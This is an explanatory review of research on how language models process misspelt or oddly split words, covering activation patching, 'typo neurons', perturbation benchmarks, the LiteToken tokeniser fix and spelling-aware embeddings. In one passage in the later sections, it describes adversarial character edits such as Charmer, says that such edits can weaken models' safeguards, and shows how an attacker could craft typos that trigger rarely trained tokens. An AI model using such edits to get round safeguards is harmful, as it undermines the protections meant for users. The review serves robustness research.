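*From Tokens to Words* (2024) tested whether Llama 2 7B could recover words that had been broken into fragments. It took words that the tokeniser normally keeps whole and either split them without changing a letter or added a typo. It then checked whether the entry in the model's vocabulary closest to the last fragment's vector was the original word. Around layer 15 of 32, this was true of more than 80% of the correctly spelt words but only about 40% of those with typos. When a match in any layer counted, the figures rose to 93% and 66%.

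Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the wrong letters, not just the splitting. The typos may have produced harder splits than the artificial ones, so the gap only roughly measures the letters' effect. A model can also answer correctly without recovering a vector close to that of the original word.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced how Llama 2 7B joins word fragments. They used activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of the model into another to test its effect. For example, the model recovered *poor* well from *po* and *or*, but recovered *error* badly from *err* and *or*. They copied the second layer's attention output from the *poor* run into the *error* run. Over thousands of such pairs, this moved the final vector 53% of the way towards the word from the successful run, more than copying any other single component did.

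The result differed when two words shared their first fragment, as in *fo lder* and *fo od*. Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention apparently brings information about the earlier fragment to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines the two. Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in all twelve models they tested, within the first 6% to 30% of the layers.

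Where a word is split also matters. Llama 2 continued *ad vanced* much as it continued the whole word *advanced*, but after *advance d* it continued as though the *d* began a new word. All the words in this study were correctly spelt, so the study explains how a model joins fragments but not how it compensates for a wrong letter.

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) asked models to name a word from its definition, such as *cygnet* from "a young swan". They used only definitions that each model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word, turning *young* into *youneg*, for example. With one such typo, Gemma 2 2B still named 86% of the words and Gemma 2 27B named 95%.

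Tsuji and colleagues looked for "typo neurons", units in the feed-forward networks that were more active for typos than for correctly spelt words split into the same number of fragments. Gemma 2 had many of these in its early layers, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 had many in their late layers, and all three had many in their middle layers. They suggest that the neurons in the middle layers use the wider context to repair typos.

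However, switching off the 0.5% of neurons that responded most to typos reduced accuracy on correct text at least as much as on text with typos. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell from 86% to 73% with a typo and from 100% to 84% without one. The 27B model's accuracy fell from 95% to 91% with a typo and from 100% to 96% without one. Switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect in either case. The selected neurons clearly matter for understanding text, but the experiment provides little evidence that they specialise in repairing typos.

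Models seem to acquire their tolerance gradually. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, tested OLMo 2 7B at different points in training on programming tasks that contained typos or were split into tokens in unusual ways. They measured how far each change moved the vector at the end of the prompt. For both kinds of change, the average shift stabilized during training in every layer except the last, where it grew. The model also got better at solving tasks with unusual splits without being trained on them. It improved most when its developers trained it on example answers.

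### How the damage spreads

In *How Perturbations Propagate* (September 2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues compared six kinds of damage in decoder-only models, which predict each token from the ones before it. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on passages from Wikipedia.

The table gives the results for the smallest GPT-2. Prediction loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to each next token. On clean text the loss was 3.92, or a typical probability of about 1 in 50. A loss of 5.91 corresponds to about 1 in 370. Output change is the edit distance between the model's continuations of the clean and damaged texts, divided by the length of the longer continuation.

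| Damage | Loss at 5% | Loss at 30% | Output change at 5% | Output change at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 6.10 | 7.21 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Neighbouring keys | 5.91 | 7.19 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Random tokens | 4.81 | 8.57 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Random words | 4.67 | 7.38 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Synonyms | 4.21 | 5.43 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | 4.37 | 6.02 | 0.11 | 0.39 |

The much worse results for typos at 5% aren't directly comparable with those for replaced words. The first two rows change 5% of characters, which gives a five-letter word a 23% chance of at least one error, while the row for random words changes only 5% of words.

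Chan and colleagues also compared the model's vectors for clean and damaged text in each layer, and estimated how many dimensions the vectors occupied. Random characters and neighbouring keys had similar effects on both measures. They made the vectors least like the clean ones and reduced the estimated number of dimensions in early layers, whereas random tokens increased it. But a typo often changes the number of tokens, so the comparison with clean text is partly between vectors for different parts of the text.

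Chan and colleagues examined GPT-2's 144 attention heads, the separate units that carry information between tokens, to find out whether the same ones respond to each kind of damage. "Previous-token" heads attend to the token just before the current one. "Induction" heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. For each kind of damage, the researchers correlated how strongly a head performed one of these functions with how much more widely it spread its attention. For induction heads, the correlation was 0.31 with neighbouring keys, 0.27 with random characters, 0.57 with random tokens and 0.61 with shuffling. For previous-token heads, the figures were −0.22, −0.22, −0.47 and −0.67.

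Typos and random characters therefore seem to affect these heads in much the same way, and less strongly than replacing or shuffling tokens. But the correlations don't establish that changes in these heads cause the model's errors. A more direct test puts a head's clean output back into the damaged run, but it requires the clean and damaged texts to have the same number of tokens. Chan and colleagues could therefore use it only for random and shuffled tokens, where restoring heads that copy tokens tended to help most. Whether typos cause errors through the same components is still unknown. The typos were also synthetic, generated by a program that chose neighbouring keys at random.

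### Random and chosen edits

Chan and colleagues also compared random replacement tokens with tokens chosen by a version of HotFlip. Both methods changed the same positions, so the difference comes only from the choice of replacement. Chosen tokens led to higher loss in all six models. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, the loss on the smallest GPT-2 was 5.38 for chosen tokens and 4.81 for random ones, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B it was 4.48 and 3.92. At 30%, the figures were 11.03 and 8.52 for GPT-2, and 9.80 and 8.61 for Qwen.

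These edits replace whole tokens, so they aren't misspellings. The evidence on attacks that choose which letters to change comes mainly from Charmer, which also worked against Llama 2-Chat. The small losses on MMLU come from typos inserted without regard to the model, so they don't show how well GPT-5.2 would withstand an attacker. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* notes that character edits can also weaken language models' safeguards.

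An attacker could also choose misspellings using only the tokeniser. Byte-pair encoding leaves some of its intermediate merges in the vocabulary, such as *includ*, which remains after the tokeniser has learned *include* and *including*. These tokens are rare in ordinary text, so the model gets little training on them, but a typo can make the tokeniser produce them. For example, *asssembly* can become *ass* and *sembly*, although *assembly* is normally one token.

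Sun, Yang and colleagues (February 2026) found in *LiteToken* that such leftovers make up between 4% and 10% of the English tokens in six widely used tokenisers. Their method removes the leftovers without retraining the model. It splits each leftover into smaller pieces, then merges the pieces without using any leftovers. For instance, *democratically* changes from *democr* and *atically* to *democratic* and *ally*.

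The test of the method used 10,000 questions with misspellings that trigger these rare tokens. The scores are F1, which here measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one. The last column adds the published drop to the score on misspelt questions.

| Model | Tokeniser | Misspelt questions | Drop caused by misspelling | Implied score on clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
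| Qwen3-8B | Original | 79.66 | 1.78 | 81.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | LiteToken | 80.16 | 0.82 | 80.98 |
| Qwen3-32B | Original | 83.12 | 0.98 | 84.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | LiteToken | 83.30 | 0.29 | 83.59 |

Even misspellings selected for their rare tokens lower these models' scores by less than two points. LiteToken makes the drop smaller, but about half of that reduction for the 8B model, and most of it for the 32B model, comes from a lower score on clean questions. Scores on misspelt questions rise by only 0.50 points for the 8B model and 0.18 points for the 32B model.

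### Answering, correcting and counting letters

A model can often answer a question that contains a typo without correcting the typo first. To correct it, the model has to find the error, write the intended word and leave everything else alone, so Sun and colleagues tested correction separately. They asked the models to identify each misspelt word and supply the right one, and LiteToken improved the results on this task too. In Zhu and colleagues' work, however, an 8-billion-parameter model that could answer questions about misspelt passages did far worse after rewriting the passages itself.

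Reasoning about individual letters is different again. A model receives *strawberry* as a few tokens, and nothing in their vectors initially records how many times *r* occurs. It has to learn the spelling of each token from its training text. In January 2026, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, added the spelling to the vectors directly. The new vector for a token t is

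e(t) = ½ × [v(t) + (1/α) × Σ r(bᵢ, i)],

where v(t) is the token's ordinary vector, bᵢ is its i-th byte, r gives a vector for that byte and its position, and the sum covers the first 16 bytes. The constant α keeps the two parts at a similar size.

The researchers trained two models of about 800 million parameters on the same data, one with ordinary vectors and one with the new ones. The new vectors raised accuracy at counting a letter in a word from 12.6% to 27.4%, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. This progress didn't carry over to every letter task. Neither model reversed the spelling of a single word correctly, and both usually wrote the word forwards.

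The new vectors also improved general language modelling by about as much as 8% more computing power would. Correct spelling accounts for only part of this improvement. When Rabe and colleagues gave each token the spelling of another token chosen at random, the 800-million-parameter model kept about three quarters of the improvement in its prediction loss. They didn't test either model on misspelt text, so it is unknown whether knowing a token's letters helps a model handle typos.

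Much larger models also made mistakes with letters. Rabe and colleagues show examples from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 gave wrong answers to variants of the *strawberry* question. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often such mistakes occurred. But GPT-5.2, from the same generation, lost less than a point with ten typos per hundred words on MMLU, a test with no questions about how words are spelt.
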